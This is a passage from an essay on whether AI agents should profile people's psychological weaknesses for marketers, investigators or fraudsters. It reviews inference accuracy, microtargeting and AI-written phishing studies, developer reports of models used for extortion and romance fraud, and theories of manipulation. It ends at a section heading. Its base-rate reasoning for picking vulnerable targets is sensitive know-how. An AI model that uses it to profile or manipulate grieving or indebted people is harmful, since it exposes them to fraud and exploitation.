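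The kind of text may explain the difference, since people choose what to talk about in a diary but answer set questions in an interview. An agent researching a stranger usually has neither, only a staff page and some posts written for other purposes, so both sets of results may overstate how accurately it can infer personality. An agent that can talk to its subject has an advantage. *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024) tested chatbots in conversation, and *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) puts the average correlation at about .44 when the chatbot set out to assess the user. The correlation was lowest when the chatbot behaved as an ordinary assistant.

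Ordinary chats reveal something about users' personalities. In *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected 62,090 chats from 668 ChatGPT users and trained models to sort the users into three levels on each trait. Desmarais (2026) reported for Euronews, in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, that the models were right up to 61% of the time. Random guessing among three equal groups would be right 33% of the time. The researchers considered the risk to any one user small but warned of large-scale manipulation campaigns.

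### Distress and addiction

Personality is only a rough guide to weakness, because many anxious people say no firmly. Studies of mental health are closer to what a susceptibility profile contains. In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026) asked 108 adults to record a one-minute video each day about that day's most significant event. Six language models scored the transcripts for five kinds of psychological problem, and the researchers compared these scores with the participants' own daily reports.

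Over the whole period, the average correlation was .42, slightly below the .43 to .45 that close friends, relatives and clinicians typically reach. For changes from one day to the next, it fell to .28, so the models were better at telling who was generally unwell than who was having a bad day. They were best at detecting distress. Their scores for poor self-control did not reliably match the harmful drinking and drug use that clinicians had found in interviews, which suggests that an agent would judge addiction poorly from someone's account of their day.

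A correlation is hard to turn into a judgement about one person, so the last column below shows how often someone whom the model places in the upper half of a scale belongs there. A coin toss would be right 50% of the time. The figures assume that both sets of scores follow a bell curve.

| Who or what judged | Correlation with self-reports | Right about the upper half |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained models reading interviews, best trait (Zhu and colleagues) | .25 | 58% |
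| Untrained models reading diaries, average for psychological problems (Ringwald and colleagues) | .42 | 64% |
| Friends, relatives and clinicians (earlier research) | .43 to .45 | 64% to 65% |
| Trained model reading interviews, best trait (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues) | .72 | 75% |

Models trained to detect depression do fairly well. *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning* (Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) pooled studies of interviews, written answers and messages, and found that models identified 76% of depressed participants on average. *Text-Based Depression Estimation Using Machine Learning With Standard Labels* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) combined 15 models and found an average correlation of .61, rising to .69 where clinicians had made the diagnosis.

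Fisher and colleagues left out studies that used only social media posts. In many of those studies, someone reads a post and labels the writer as depressed, and the model then learns to predict that label from the same post. A high score shows that the model's predictions match the reader's labels, but those labels may be wrong about the writer. This matters for agents because the data they have is mostly posts.

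### Weaknesses people disclose to ChatGPT

An agent often doesn't need to infer a weakness, because people state it. The bookkeeper wrote that her house was too expensive on one wage. People tell chatbots much more in private, and in October 2026 several news outlets reported that ChatGPT was storing what they said. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026) is typical of these reports.

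*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, February 2026) examined ChatGPT's memory, the short notes it keeps about a user and draws on in later conversations. Eighty users obtained their data from OpenAI under European law and gave it to the researchers, who found 2,050 notes about 65 of them. For 96% of the notes, the user had not used a word such as "remember" or "store" to request one. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found nearly the same share, 95%, among 7,051 memory updates.

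About 52% of the notes contained psychological information, a broad category that includes any wish, preference or plan. Desires appeared in 73% of these notes and emotions in 14%, so roughly 7% of all notes recorded a feeling. Some of those would fit easily into a susceptibility profile. One begins, "User has been feeling lonely at times, despite having friends and family". Another describes a user who relies heavily on ChatGPT's advice because money is short and doctors are hard to reach. About a third of the participants had health information in their notes, although according to OpenAI's documentation, ChatGPT should not save sensitive details unless the user asks.

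Most of the notes accurately recorded what users had written. For example, when one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT noted that he likes Nirvana. The researchers used GPT-4o to assess the notes and checked its assessments on a sample. They found that 77% of the notes repeated or paraphrased the user's words, 14% followed logically from them, and 9% had weak support or none. Some of the unsupported notes may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o did not see.

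The notes aren't linked to anything a requester wants, and users can read and delete them. According to InternetUA's *ChatGPT складає психологічний профіль кожного користувача* (2026), OpenAI replaced the memory system in January 2026, after the researchers had collected their data. The study still shows why research on inference understates what an agent may know. An agent with access to such notes could report a user's loneliness without guessing.

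### A worked example with base rates

When an agent has to guess whether someone has a weakness, its accuracy depends heavily on how common that weakness is. Suppose a marketer has a list of 10,000 people, 5% of whom have a gambling problem. The agent's detector correctly flags 70% of them and wrongly flags 20% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the problem | 350 | 150 | 500 |
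| Does not have it | 1,900 | 7,600 | 9,500 |
| Total | 2,250 | 7,750 | 10,000 |

Of the 2,250 people flagged, only 350, about 16%, have the problem. The detector is wrong about a smaller share of the people without the problem than of those with it, but there are nineteen times as many people without it. In general, the share of flagged people who have a weakness is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of all people who have it (the base rate), *s* is the share of those people that the detector catches, and *f* is the share of the others that it wrongly flags.

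This detector is realistic. Its success rates for people with and without the problem (70% and 80%) average 75%, slightly better than the 71% that Fisher and colleagues found for depression. A more accurate detector would help less than one might expect. Xu, Zheng and Long (2026), in *Applications of machine learning algorithms to detect digital addiction*, report detectors that correctly classify 86% of people with the addiction and 86% of those without it, but these use survey answers and bodily measurements that an agent reading posts would not have. Such a detector would flag 1,760 people on the marketer's list, and only 24% of them would have the problem.

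The marketer may still find the weaker detector worth paying for, even though most of the people it flags aren't gamblers. A random call reaches a gambler 5% of the time, while a call to someone flagged does so 16% of the time. He can reach 350 of the 500 gamblers with less than a quarter of the calls it would take to call everyone.

The result also changes if the agent already knows something about the person. Suppose that 40% of recently widowed people are lonely, and that an agent applies a detector of the same quality to 10,000 of them. It flags 2,800 who are lonely and 1,200 who are not, so 70% of its flags are correct. Most of that accuracy comes from knowing, through a death notice, that the person was recently widowed. An agent that starts from a fact about someone's life can therefore draw fairly reliable conclusions with a tool that would be nearly useless on a general list.

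### Harm from a false profile

A marketer's wrong guess about the bookkeeper may only puzzle her, but a wrong guess can do more harm when the requester is an investigator or a recruiter. If an agent tells the investigator that she probably gambles, he may treat her as a suspect and stop looking at the colleague who approved the double payments. If it tells the recruiter that she is anxious, he may not call her about a job, and she will never know about it.

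A false claim about her mind is also harder to correct than other errors, such as those in the volunteers' dossiers. She can disprove a wrong date of birth with a passport, but she has no document to show that she isn't lonely, and a denial may look like embarrassment. Dash and colleagues warn that a system could manipulate a user based on a mistaken picture of their mind. They also found signs that ChatGPT's earlier notes may influence later ones, so one mistake could affect what the system records next.

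These errors may affect some groups more than others. Ringwald and colleagues could not test their method for bias across demographic groups. They warn that models trained mostly on English text may treat behaviour that is normal in another culture as a sign of illness.

### Unreliable, or accurate enough to be dangerous

The evidence partly supports the claim that inferred profiles are unreliable, and a defender of profiling might argue that this makes them harmless. Untrained models reading interviews did little better than chance, and researchers who work with inferred profiles warn against relying on them. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026), a study that inferred such profiles from chat logs, cautions that its method "should not be used to make claims about any individual's actual personality".

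However, the conclusion doesn't follow. Unreliable profiles harm the people they misdescribe, and a detector that is wrong about most people can still lead a requester to hundreds of vulnerable ones, as the marketer's list shows. The argument would also stop holding as models improve, and training has already produced much higher correlations.

The rival argument for refusing is that the inferences are accurate enough to be dangerous. The evidence for this is good for general distress, where models reading diaries do about as well as people close to the writer, and better for weaknesses that people state themselves. It is weaker for addiction, day-to-day changes and personality inferred from a few posts. Accuracy about a weakness also doesn't establish that a message tailored to it would work, which separate experiments test. This argument alone would give an agent no reason to withhold a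 guess that was probably wrong.

An agent has reason for restraint whether its inferences about a person are right or wrong, but the remedies differ. Better evidence can correct a wrong inference. If an investigator needs to know whether a bookkeeper is in debt, the agent can look for a court judgment, report its contents and date, and leave out guesses based on her tone. It can also mark a conclusion as uncertain, though its own sense of certainty is a poor guide to accuracy.

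Checking a conclusion further or adding "probably" to it doesn't protect the person being profiled when the conclusion is correct and the requester wants to use it to pressure her. Further checking makes the finding more useful against her, and a marketer can act on a probability.

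## Whether messages fitted to a person work better

Even if the marketer's agent is right that Denise Harrow is lonely, knowing it helps the marketer only if a letter written for a lonely widow persuades her better than the letter he would send to anyone else. Advertisers and political campaigners use the term microtargeting for choosing or writing messages to fit the known or inferred traits of individuals or small groups. Most experiments on microtargeting have used advertisements or political arguments, and the average gain has been small or nonexistent. Fraud needs separate treatment because a fraudster's message works differently and a handful of victims is enough to make fraud profitable.

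### Advertisements matched to personality

The best-known early evidence comes from *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017), which describes three advertising campaigns on Facebook. Facebook did not let advertisers select people by personality, so in two of the campaigns the researchers selected them by a single like. For example, users who liked "Stargate" tended to be introverts. The largest campaign advertised a British beauty retailer to women, who saw an ad suited to either extraverts or introverts. It reached 3.1 million users and led to 390 purchases. Women whose ad matched their presumed personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy as those whose ad did not, although they clicked no more often.

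The ratio is impressive, but it is based on few sales. About 15 in every 100,000 women bought something after a matching ad, compared with about 10 after a mismatched one. A second campaign, for a crossword app, reached 84,176 people. Matching ads had a similar advantage there, mainly among people who prefer the familiar to the new. In the third campaign, for a puzzle game, 0.37% of the people reached by a tailored ad installed the game, compared with 0.32% of those reached by the company's usual ad.

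Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018), in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, objected that these designs cannot show what caused the difference. Matz's team chose the audiences but did not assign people to ads at random. Facebook's software chose which members of each audience saw which ad, favouring people it predicted would respond. If the software happened to show the matching ads to keener shoppers, sales would have risen even if the wording made no difference. Matz's team replied that the software was very unlikely to explain their results, but neither side could settle the matter without random assignment.

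### AI-written messages in 2024

When those campaigns ran, a person had to write every version of an ad. Language models removed that need, and in 2024 three research teams published tests of whether models could also tailor the messages.

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) tested advertisements and political appeals that OpenAI's models wrote for particular personalities and moral outlooks. Across seven small studies with 1,788 participants, people often rated a message as more persuasive when it suited them. Matching the message to the person worked for extraversion and openness but not for agreeableness. Telling participants that an AI had written the ads for different personalities did not noticeably weaken the effect.

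The results for what people would pay were less consistent. In one study of an iPhone ad written for extraverts, people who scored one standard deviation higher on extraversion offered about $33 more for the phone. (A standard deviation is the typical distance of a score from the average.) In a stricter test, where each of 320 people saw only one version of an ad, the matched version still earned higher ratings, but the researchers could not detect any increase in what people would pay.

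In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) ran four studies in which British volunteers each rated ten political ads. The first study had 440 volunteers and the others had about 800 each. Ads closer to a volunteer's own level of openness scored slightly higher. The advantage was smaller when AI had rewritten the ads, and with the older of the two models it was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers estimated that matching would persuade an extra 2,490 people in every 100,000. They counted people as persuaded when their rating crossed the midpoint of a five-point scale, so the figure does not measure changed votes. Warnings may not help much, since *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* found that matched ads kept their advantage among people who had been told about the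 practice.

The third team measured opinions instead of ratings and found no advantage for tailored messages. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write 200-word messages on four policy issues for 8,587 participants, using up to nine facts about the reader, such as age, education and party. On average, the tailored messages moved opinion by 4.83 percentage points and a single untailored message by 6.20, a difference that could be due to chance. Giving the model more facts did not help. On sanctions against China, the tailored messages did clearly worse.

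Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have written for a stereotype, such as the typical Democrat, instead of the actual reader. They also found that tailored messages moved people aged 46 and over more than younger people, which matters if the likely subjects are people of the bookkeeper's age. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed with critics who warned against reading too much into the overall result. They had tested one model with one set of instructions, and they expected later work to find some advantage to tailoring.

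### Debates, conversations and field trials

Later experiments let the model talk with people. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, ran 600 short online debates with 900 people, who each faced another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that participants agreed more with their opponent afterward were 81% higher than in debates between two people who knew nothing about each other. Human debaters who received the same facts did no better than those without them.

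That comparison mixes the effect of the facts with the effect of debating an AI. Isolating the effect of the facts requires comparing GPT-4 with and without them. The original paper reported a significant difference there too, but that result came from a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) gives a best estimate of a 48.7% increase in the odds, with a plausible range from a 2.9% decrease to a 127.6% increase. The study therefore no longer establishes that personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive, though it remains compatible with a large effect.

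In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a much larger study with a more precise result, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 British adults to discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Some models were given the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and some training methods also used nine personal details such as age and party. On average, this information added 0.43 percentage points to the change in opinion, and no method added more than one point.

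Other choices mattered far more than tailoring. Talking with a model changed opinions by about three points more than reading a message from the same model, which made conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one in two American studies, but it found no clear advantage for conversation either.

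Tests outside surveys have also been discouraging for microtargeting. For *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* (2026), El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues paid for ads on Meta's platforms aimed at British women, men, young adults and people over 55. Language models had tailored some of the ads to each group by tone, theme or emphasis. None of these methods reliably got more likes, comments or shares than an untailored ad, and some got fewer. When older adults judged which ad would appeal to people their age, they favoured the one kind of tailoring that had significantly lowered engagement. As in 2017, the platform's software influenced who saw which ad, so the results show how ads perform in practice but cannot isolate the effect of the wording.

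*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested charity appeals in two studies. Personalised messages raised more money than generic ones in one study but not the other. Messages written for the wrong kind of person did worse in both.

The most realistic recent trial, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), did not test tailoring but shows how much the setting matters. The researchers gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot. For some of them, it quietly argued against their view on a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, these voters' opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for participants who had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued with them. The main obstacle was that the covert chatbot had too few chances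 to argue. Four in ten people in that group never met an argument about basic income, even after the researchers added features that steered users towards economic topics.

This is reassuring about hidden political persuasion in everyday chatbots, but less so for the bookkeeper, because a financial adviser who phones her can be the one to bring up money.

### Why the results differ

The experiments asked different questions, as the table shows.

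| Study | Tailored message compared with | What the researchers measured | Gain from tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues (2017), largest campaign | An ad for the opposite personality | Purchases | About 5 per 100,000 people reached |
| Matz and colleagues (2024) | Mostly ads for other personalities | Ratings and stated willingness to pay | Higher ratings, inconsistent results for money |
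| Simchon and colleagues | Ads further from the reader's personality | Ratings | Small |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | An untailored message | Opinions | None detected |
| Salvi and colleagues, corrected | The same model without personal facts | Opinions after a debate | Uncertain |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | The same models without personal data | Opinions after a conversation | 0.43 percentage points |
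| El Fraihi and colleagues | An untailored ad | Likes, comments and shares | None detected |

Tailoring looks most effective when tailored messages are compared with messages meant for someone else. In Hackenburg and Margetts's study, tailored messages scored 1.7 points above messages fitted to the wrong traits, though that gap too could be chance, and 1.4 points below the untailored message. A study without the untailored message might have presented the same data as a success for microtargeting. For a marketer, the useful comparison is with the untailored message he would otherwise send.

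The results also depend on whether researchers measure what people say or what they do, which partly explains why two meta-analyses reach different conclusions. Yeo, Chu and Li (2025), in *How persuasive is personalized advertising?*, combined 53 experiments and found that personalised ads generally beat generic ones on attitudes and intentions, because people saw them as more relevant. Perla, Maran and colleagues (2026), in *The (In)effectiveness of psychological targeting*, reviewed 41 studies of personality targeting and found a negligible effect on behaviour. Once they allowed for flaws in the studies, the effect of the whole process, from guessing someone's personality to changing what they do, was close to zero.

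Much of that failure happens at the first step, when the advertiser infers personality from online traces. According to Perla and colleagues, these traces predict only about 5% of the variation in personality, a correlation of roughly .22. An advertiser who is often wrong about people will often send them the wrong message. An agent that has read a death notice and a remark about lonely weekends does not face this problem, so the near-zero result is weak evidence about how well a message works when it is based on a weakness the subject has disclosed.

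In a conversation, a model can use a person's replies to adjust what it says, so a profile may add less. A profile could matter more in a letter, whose writer gets no such feedback, although the experiments with single messages give little sign that it does.

Researchers may also have used the wrong personal facts. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) attributes the conflicting findings partly to differences in how researchers use personal data, and cites work that recommends using psychological traits rather than simple demographics. In *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior*, Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues analysed 702 tests of messages matched to people's motives. The average effect was modest, a correlation of .17 according to Simchon and colleagues. Matching worked best when it addressed a person's context rather than a lasting trait, and bereavement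 and debt are closer to context.

Researchers have barely tested messages fitted to weaknesses such as grief, debt or addiction, and none of the experiments in the table used one. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that most studies of AI persuasion use the same message for everyone. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) criticises earlier work for concentrating on public policy and on participants in the United States and Britain.

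### Phishing and the people who fall for scams

Personal facts can help a fraudster even when they would not help a political campaigner, because a phishing email only has to look genuine long enough for the reader to click, while a political message has to change what someone thinks. For example, an email about a professor's own grant is convincing because few strangers would know about the grant.

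In 2024, Heiding and colleagues tested whether personalised phishing emails work better, in the experiment that the Japanese whaling defence was modelled on. They had 101 volunteers. One group received ordinary phishing emails taken from existing examples, and 12% clicked the link. Human experts wrote personalised emails for a second group, and 54% clicked. The click rate was also 54% when a language model researched each person and wrote the email without help, and 56% when a human could correct the model's work. The information the model gathered was accurate and useful for 88% of the volunteers.

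Each group had only about 25 people, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap between 12% and 54% is too wide to be chance. The gap doesn't measure personalisation alone, because the ordinary emails were also less carefully written and nobody received a well-written email without personal facts. After clicking, a real victim would still have to enter a password or send money before losing anything. The firmest result is that the model matched the experts at a task that used to need skilled labour.

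In 2025, the news agency Reuters and Heiding had several commercial chatbots write phishing emails aimed at pensioners and sent them to 108 older volunteers in California. About 11% clicked. The chatbots wrote for older people in general without researching each recipient, and no group received human-written emails for comparison. The test therefore shows that chatbots can write phishing emails that fool some older people, but not that these emails work better than a fraudster's own or that personal details would have raised the click rate.

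Age alone is a poor guide to who gets deceived. In *Susceptibility to Spear-Phishing Emails* (2019), Tian Lin and colleagues sent simulated phishing emails to 100 younger and 58 older internet users over three weeks, and 43% of them clicked at least once. Older women were the most susceptible group, but many young people clicked too. In a 2014 study of 639 older Americans without dementia, Bryan James and colleagues found that those who scored higher on a questionnaire about habits such as listening to telemarketers tended to have lower wellbeing, less social support and weaker financial knowledge.

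The study closest to the bookkeeper's situation is *Is Psychological Vulnerability Related to the Experience of Fraud in Older Adults?* (2013), by Peter Lichtenberg, Laurie Stickney and Daniel Paulson. In a national survey of 4,440 older Americans, 14% of those who were both most depressed and least satisfied with their social lives reported being defrauded in the previous five years, compared with 4.1% of everyone else. Being defrauded can make someone depressed and withdrawn, so the survey could not establish which came first. But in a follow-up published in 2016, depression predicted new cases of fraud over the next four years, which suggests that the depression comes first in at least some cases.

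### Threat reports from AI developers

Criminals already use AI to study the people they want to deceive or threaten. Anthropic's threat report of August 2025 describes a criminal who used its programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. The agent examined the victims' financial records to decide how much to demand, and drafted ransom notes tailored to frighten each victim. Another criminal used Claude to build profiles of victims' behaviour from data that malware had stolen from their computers.

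The same report covers a service for romance fraud, in which a criminal pretends to be in love with someone to get money. The service ran on the messaging app Telegram, had more than 10,000 users a month and advertised Claude's emotional intelligence. Its users could get warm, fluent replies to send to the people they were deceiving.

In February 2026, Google reported that a hacking group linked to the Iranian government had used its model Gemini for espionage. The group gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona or a story that would get the person to respond. This resembles the marketer's request about the bookkeeper, since in both cases someone supplies a name and asks which approach is most likely to succeed.

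Developers choose which cases to publish, and they seldom learn how much money the victims lost or whether the criminal would have succeeded without AI. Their reports therefore show only that some criminals think it worthwhile to have an AI system study their victims, not how common this misuse is or how much the profiles helped.

### Small average effects and selected victims

The experiments largely support the claim that targeting barely works for political messages and for consumer advertising based on guessed personality. The best current estimate is that personal data adds less than half a percentage point to the persuasive effect of a political conversation. A critic of refusals could use these results to argue that an agent that refuses to write a susceptibility profile protects no one.

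That figure is an average over tens of thousands of ordinary adults, however, and an average can hide a large effect on a few. If tailoring moves a fraction *q* of people by an extra *d* points and has no effect on the rest, the average gain is *q* × *d*. A gain of 0.43 points could mean that everyone moved by an extra 0.43 points, or that one person in twenty moved by an extra 8.6 and tailoring had no effect on anyone else (0.05 × 8.6 = 0.43). The published average alone can't distinguish these cases, so it isn't evidence for the second. Hackenburg and Margetts also found no difference in the effect of tailoring by gender, education or party. But none of these experiments sorted people by loneliness or debt, which are traits someone profiling susceptibility would use to find the one in twenty.

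The experiments also don't test what may be the most valuable use of a profile, which is choosing whom to target. Researchers recruit people first and then vary the message, but a fraudster can send the same message only to people likely to fall for it, as those who buy lists of likely victims from data brokers do. If the ratio in Lichtenberg's survey held for a single scam, a list of depressed and isolated people would yield more than three times as many victims as a random list of the same length. Matz and colleagues warned in 2017 that someone could show online casino advertisements to people whose traits are associated with pathological gambling.

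The size of the harm matters too. Opinion studies measure how far the typical person's view shifts, but the damage from fraud depends on how much the few who fall for it can lose. Five extra purchases per 100,000 people is a minor gain for a cosmetics shop, but five extra fraud victims could lose their savings, and a fraudster who steals $50,000 from each has made $250,000.

No experiment has tested how much more effective a susceptibility profile makes a fraud, and a realistic one would have to put grieving or indebted people at risk. The evidence that these profiles cause harm is therefore indirect, and comes from the phishing trials, the surveys of victims and what criminals have been caught doing. This evidence is stronger for deception than for honest selling. An adviser who mentions the bookkeeper's husband may win no more meetings than one who sends a plain letter, and may put her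 off.

If so, the critic's premise also weakens the case for writing the profile, because a marketer loses almost nothing when the agent leaves out that she is lonely.

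## Persuasion, exploitation and the argument for refusing

The marketer may lose little by leaving out Denise Harrow's loneliness, but that is a reason to leave it out only if using it would wrong her. If his product is sound and she never learns about the profile, whether he wrongs her depends on how his call differs from other ways of influencing people, most of which nobody minds.

### From informing to exploiting

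| Term | Meaning | What the adviser might do |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Giving someone facts to use as she likes | Post her a list of his services and fees |
| Tailoring | Fitting the content or form of a message to its reader | Include the page about selling a house and leave out the one about school fees |
| Persuading | Offering reasons that she can weigh and reject | Argue that the money from the house would lose value in a current account |
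| Manipulating | Interfering with how she weighs her reasons | Telephone on a Sunday evening because she is loneliest then, and pretend it is chance |
| Exploiting | Taking unfair advantage of her weakness or bad situation | Charge her double because she is too tired to compare fees |

Tailoring, manipulation and exploitation can overlap, but they are different things. An adviser can tailor a fair argument to a client as easily as a trick, so tailoring is not wrong in itself. He can also exploit a tired client without manipulating her, by openly stating a double fee and relying on her tiredness to get her to agree. Friends who use a made-up excuse to lure someone to dinner manipulate her but don't take unfair advantage of her.

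People largely agree about informing and persuading. They disagree about manipulation, and the rival accounts give different answers about the adviser's call.

### Hidden influence, mistakes and diverging interests

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decision by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. The influence is hidden if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it. Persuasion and coercion are open, since someone who faces an argument or a threat usually knows it. Hiding an attempt to influence people prevents them from taking it into account when they decide.

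One of their examples resembles the bookkeeper's case. A psychiatrist may advertise to people who visit a health website, but he manipulates them if he shows his advertisements only to those who seem depressed, at the hours when they probably feel worst. Treatment might still help them, but Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation harms a person's decision-making whatever the outcome. It can lead people towards goals they have not chosen, or get them to act for reasons that are not really their own. Susser and colleagues accept that a greater benefit can justify this harm, for instance when someone's life is in immediate danger.

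On this account, the adviser has manipulated the bookkeeper even if his product is sound. She knows he is selling something, but not that he used a note she wrote to her choir to decide when to approach her and in what tone, so she misjudges why a stranger is being so understanding.

The definition leaves out nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure, which are hard to miss but which most people call manipulative, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out. The philosopher Robert Noggle, who wrote that entry, offered a rival account in *Manipulative Actions* (1996). He described manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them, such as that a belief should be true or an emotion should suit the situation. In his 2025 book, Noggle extends this account to pressure, arguing that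 someone who gives in to nagging against her better judgement has also made a mistake. On this view, manipulation works by getting people to make either kind of mistake.

The adviser is easier to defend on Noggle's account. He leads the bookkeeper into a mistake if she agrees to meet him because she takes his warmth for friendship, but not if she agrees because she needs advice about the house money. An agent preparing the call cannot know which reason she will have.

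In *Digital Market Manipulation*, the legal scholar Ryan Calo (2014) looks instead at the interests of the two sides. He answers the objection that salespeople have always sized up their customers. A good salesperson notices an expensive watch and adjusts the pitch, but she meets one customer at a time and learns only what that customer reveals. Mass advertising reaches everyone but uses only general knowledge about people. Firms can now combine the two, which Calo calls "the systemization of the personal". He doesn't object to this where it helps the customer, as when a hotel chain remembers that a guest needs a hypoallergenic pillow. He wants regulators and courts to step in where the firm's interests clearly diverge from the customer's, as when a florist raises the price for a buyer who has just quarrelled with her spouse.

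Calo also concedes that someone who does not know a firm is using information about her does not suffer the unease of being watched, and that someone who gains from the use does not suffer the other kind of privacy harm he describes. If the adviser's service is worth its fee, there is little wrong with the call under Calo's theory, though Susser and colleagues would still object.

Three other approaches to the bookkeeper show where the accounts agree.

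A grief counsellor posts her a leaflet about a free group that meets on Saturdays. The leaflet explains that the counsellor writes to families named in death notices. The counsellor contacts her because she is grieving, but hides nothing, doesn't mislead her and serves her interests. The leaflet would become like the psychiatrist's advertisement if the counsellor charged for the sessions and sent it by text message on a Sunday evening, without saying why she was receiving it.

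In a letter, a life insurer asks her what would become of the people who depend on her. As far as her public traces show, nobody else lives on her wage. The letter stirs up a fear that doesn't fit her situation, which is a mistake in Noggle's sense. Her interests and the insurer's diverge because she would pay for cover she doesn't need. Whether the influence is hidden depends on the letter's timing and appearance. If it arrives a week after the death notice, she may guess why, but if it looks like a mass mailing, she probably won't. If her husband had held a policy with the same company, a letter telling her how to claim would also have used his death, but she would have been glad to get it.

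A fraudster phones the widow, claims to administer her husband's pension, and asks for her bank details by Friday so that she doesn't lose a widow's payment. This is wrong under every account. A rule against fraud would be enough to prohibit it, but wouldn't prohibit what the insurer does.

Some philosophers doubt that manipulation is usually wrong. In a 2025 book, Shlomo Cohen argues that it has no strict definition and "is not even typically bad", because people constantly use small manipulations to put each other at ease. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan holds that when manipulation is wrong, it breaks the terms of the relationship between the two people. These views explain why the bookkeeper's friends may play on her dread of weekends to get her out of the house, but a stranger may not play on it to sell her something.

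An agent does not have to settle this dispute. The philosopher Anne Barnhill suggests that in practical ethics it is often more useful to identify the feature of an influence that people object to and ask whether it is a problem. In a susceptibility profile, that feature is the use of a person's weakness to make them less able to weigh a request. Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition of manipulation covers both deception and "playing upon a supposed weakness".

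Susser and colleagues count only intentional influence as manipulation. By that definition, there may be no manipulation in this case, because the marketer asked simply for the best approach and it is doubtful that an agent has intentions in the relevant sense. Marcia Baron argues that a person manipulates if they aim to get their way and are reckless about the means. Michael Klenk counts influence as manipulative if the influencer doesn't care whether it gives the other person real reasons. On either view, a marketer who asks for whatever works without asking how is responsible for what follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that this extends to designers who take too little care over how their systems influence people.

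### Vulnerable groups and vulnerable moments

The word "vulnerable" usually suggests a group, such as children, refugees or people with disabilities. Research ethics has long treated vulnerability this way. *Vulnerable data subjects* (Malgieri and Niklas, 2020) cites the Belmont Report and the Declaration of Helsinki, two guidelines on research with human participants that call for special treatment of vulnerable groups.

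An agent with a list of such groups would see no reason to be careful with Denise Harrow, who is 58, has a steady job and handles money for a living. In January she had a husband and, it seems, a second income in the house. Events in February made her easier to influence.

Group labels can also hurt the people they are meant to protect. A bank that regarded all widows as incapable might delay transfers they had good reason to make. Critics of labels therefore treat vulnerability as part of being human, since anyone can fall ill or lose someone. Their opponents reply that this view hides the injustice particular groups suffer.

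The philosophers Catriona Mackenzie, Wendy Rogers and Susan Dodds accommodate both views by sorting vulnerability by its source. Inherent vulnerability comes from having a body and needing other people. Situational vulnerability comes from circumstances such as losing a job or a husband. Some situational vulnerability is also pathogenic, meaning a bad relationship or institution causes it, or an attempt to help makes matters worse. The vulnerability a susceptibility profile creates is pathogenic. Bereavement has already made the bookkeeper easier to influence, and giving strangers a description of how to use her bereavement makes her easier still to influence.

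Malgieri and Niklas favour the bioethicist Florencia Luna's idea that vulnerability comes in layers. Everyone is vulnerable, but some people have more layers than others, and layers come and go with time and place. The bookkeeper's layers are her grief, an empty house, a single wage and a house sale to manage. Selling the house may remove one, and another may ease over a year. On Luna's account, people who deal with the bookkeeper should avoid making any layer worse, and should remove or reduce layers where they can. An agent can nearly always meet the first duty by not writing the profile.

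Firms have taken an interest in vulnerable moments as well as vulnerable groups. According to a 2017 newspaper report on internal Facebook documents, recounted by Susser and colleagues, the company could detect when teenage users felt insecure or worthless. Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements. Calo mentions a marketing study that advised companies to sell beauty products at women's "prime vulnerability moments", which it identified as Monday mornings.

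If vulnerability is a situation rather than a trait, an agent has to examine each finding and its date, and it has no reason to refuse every task about a widow. The recruiter can approach the bookkeeper about a job. A rule that stopped him because her husband had died would deny her the chance of a better wage when she could most use one.

### The argument in five premises

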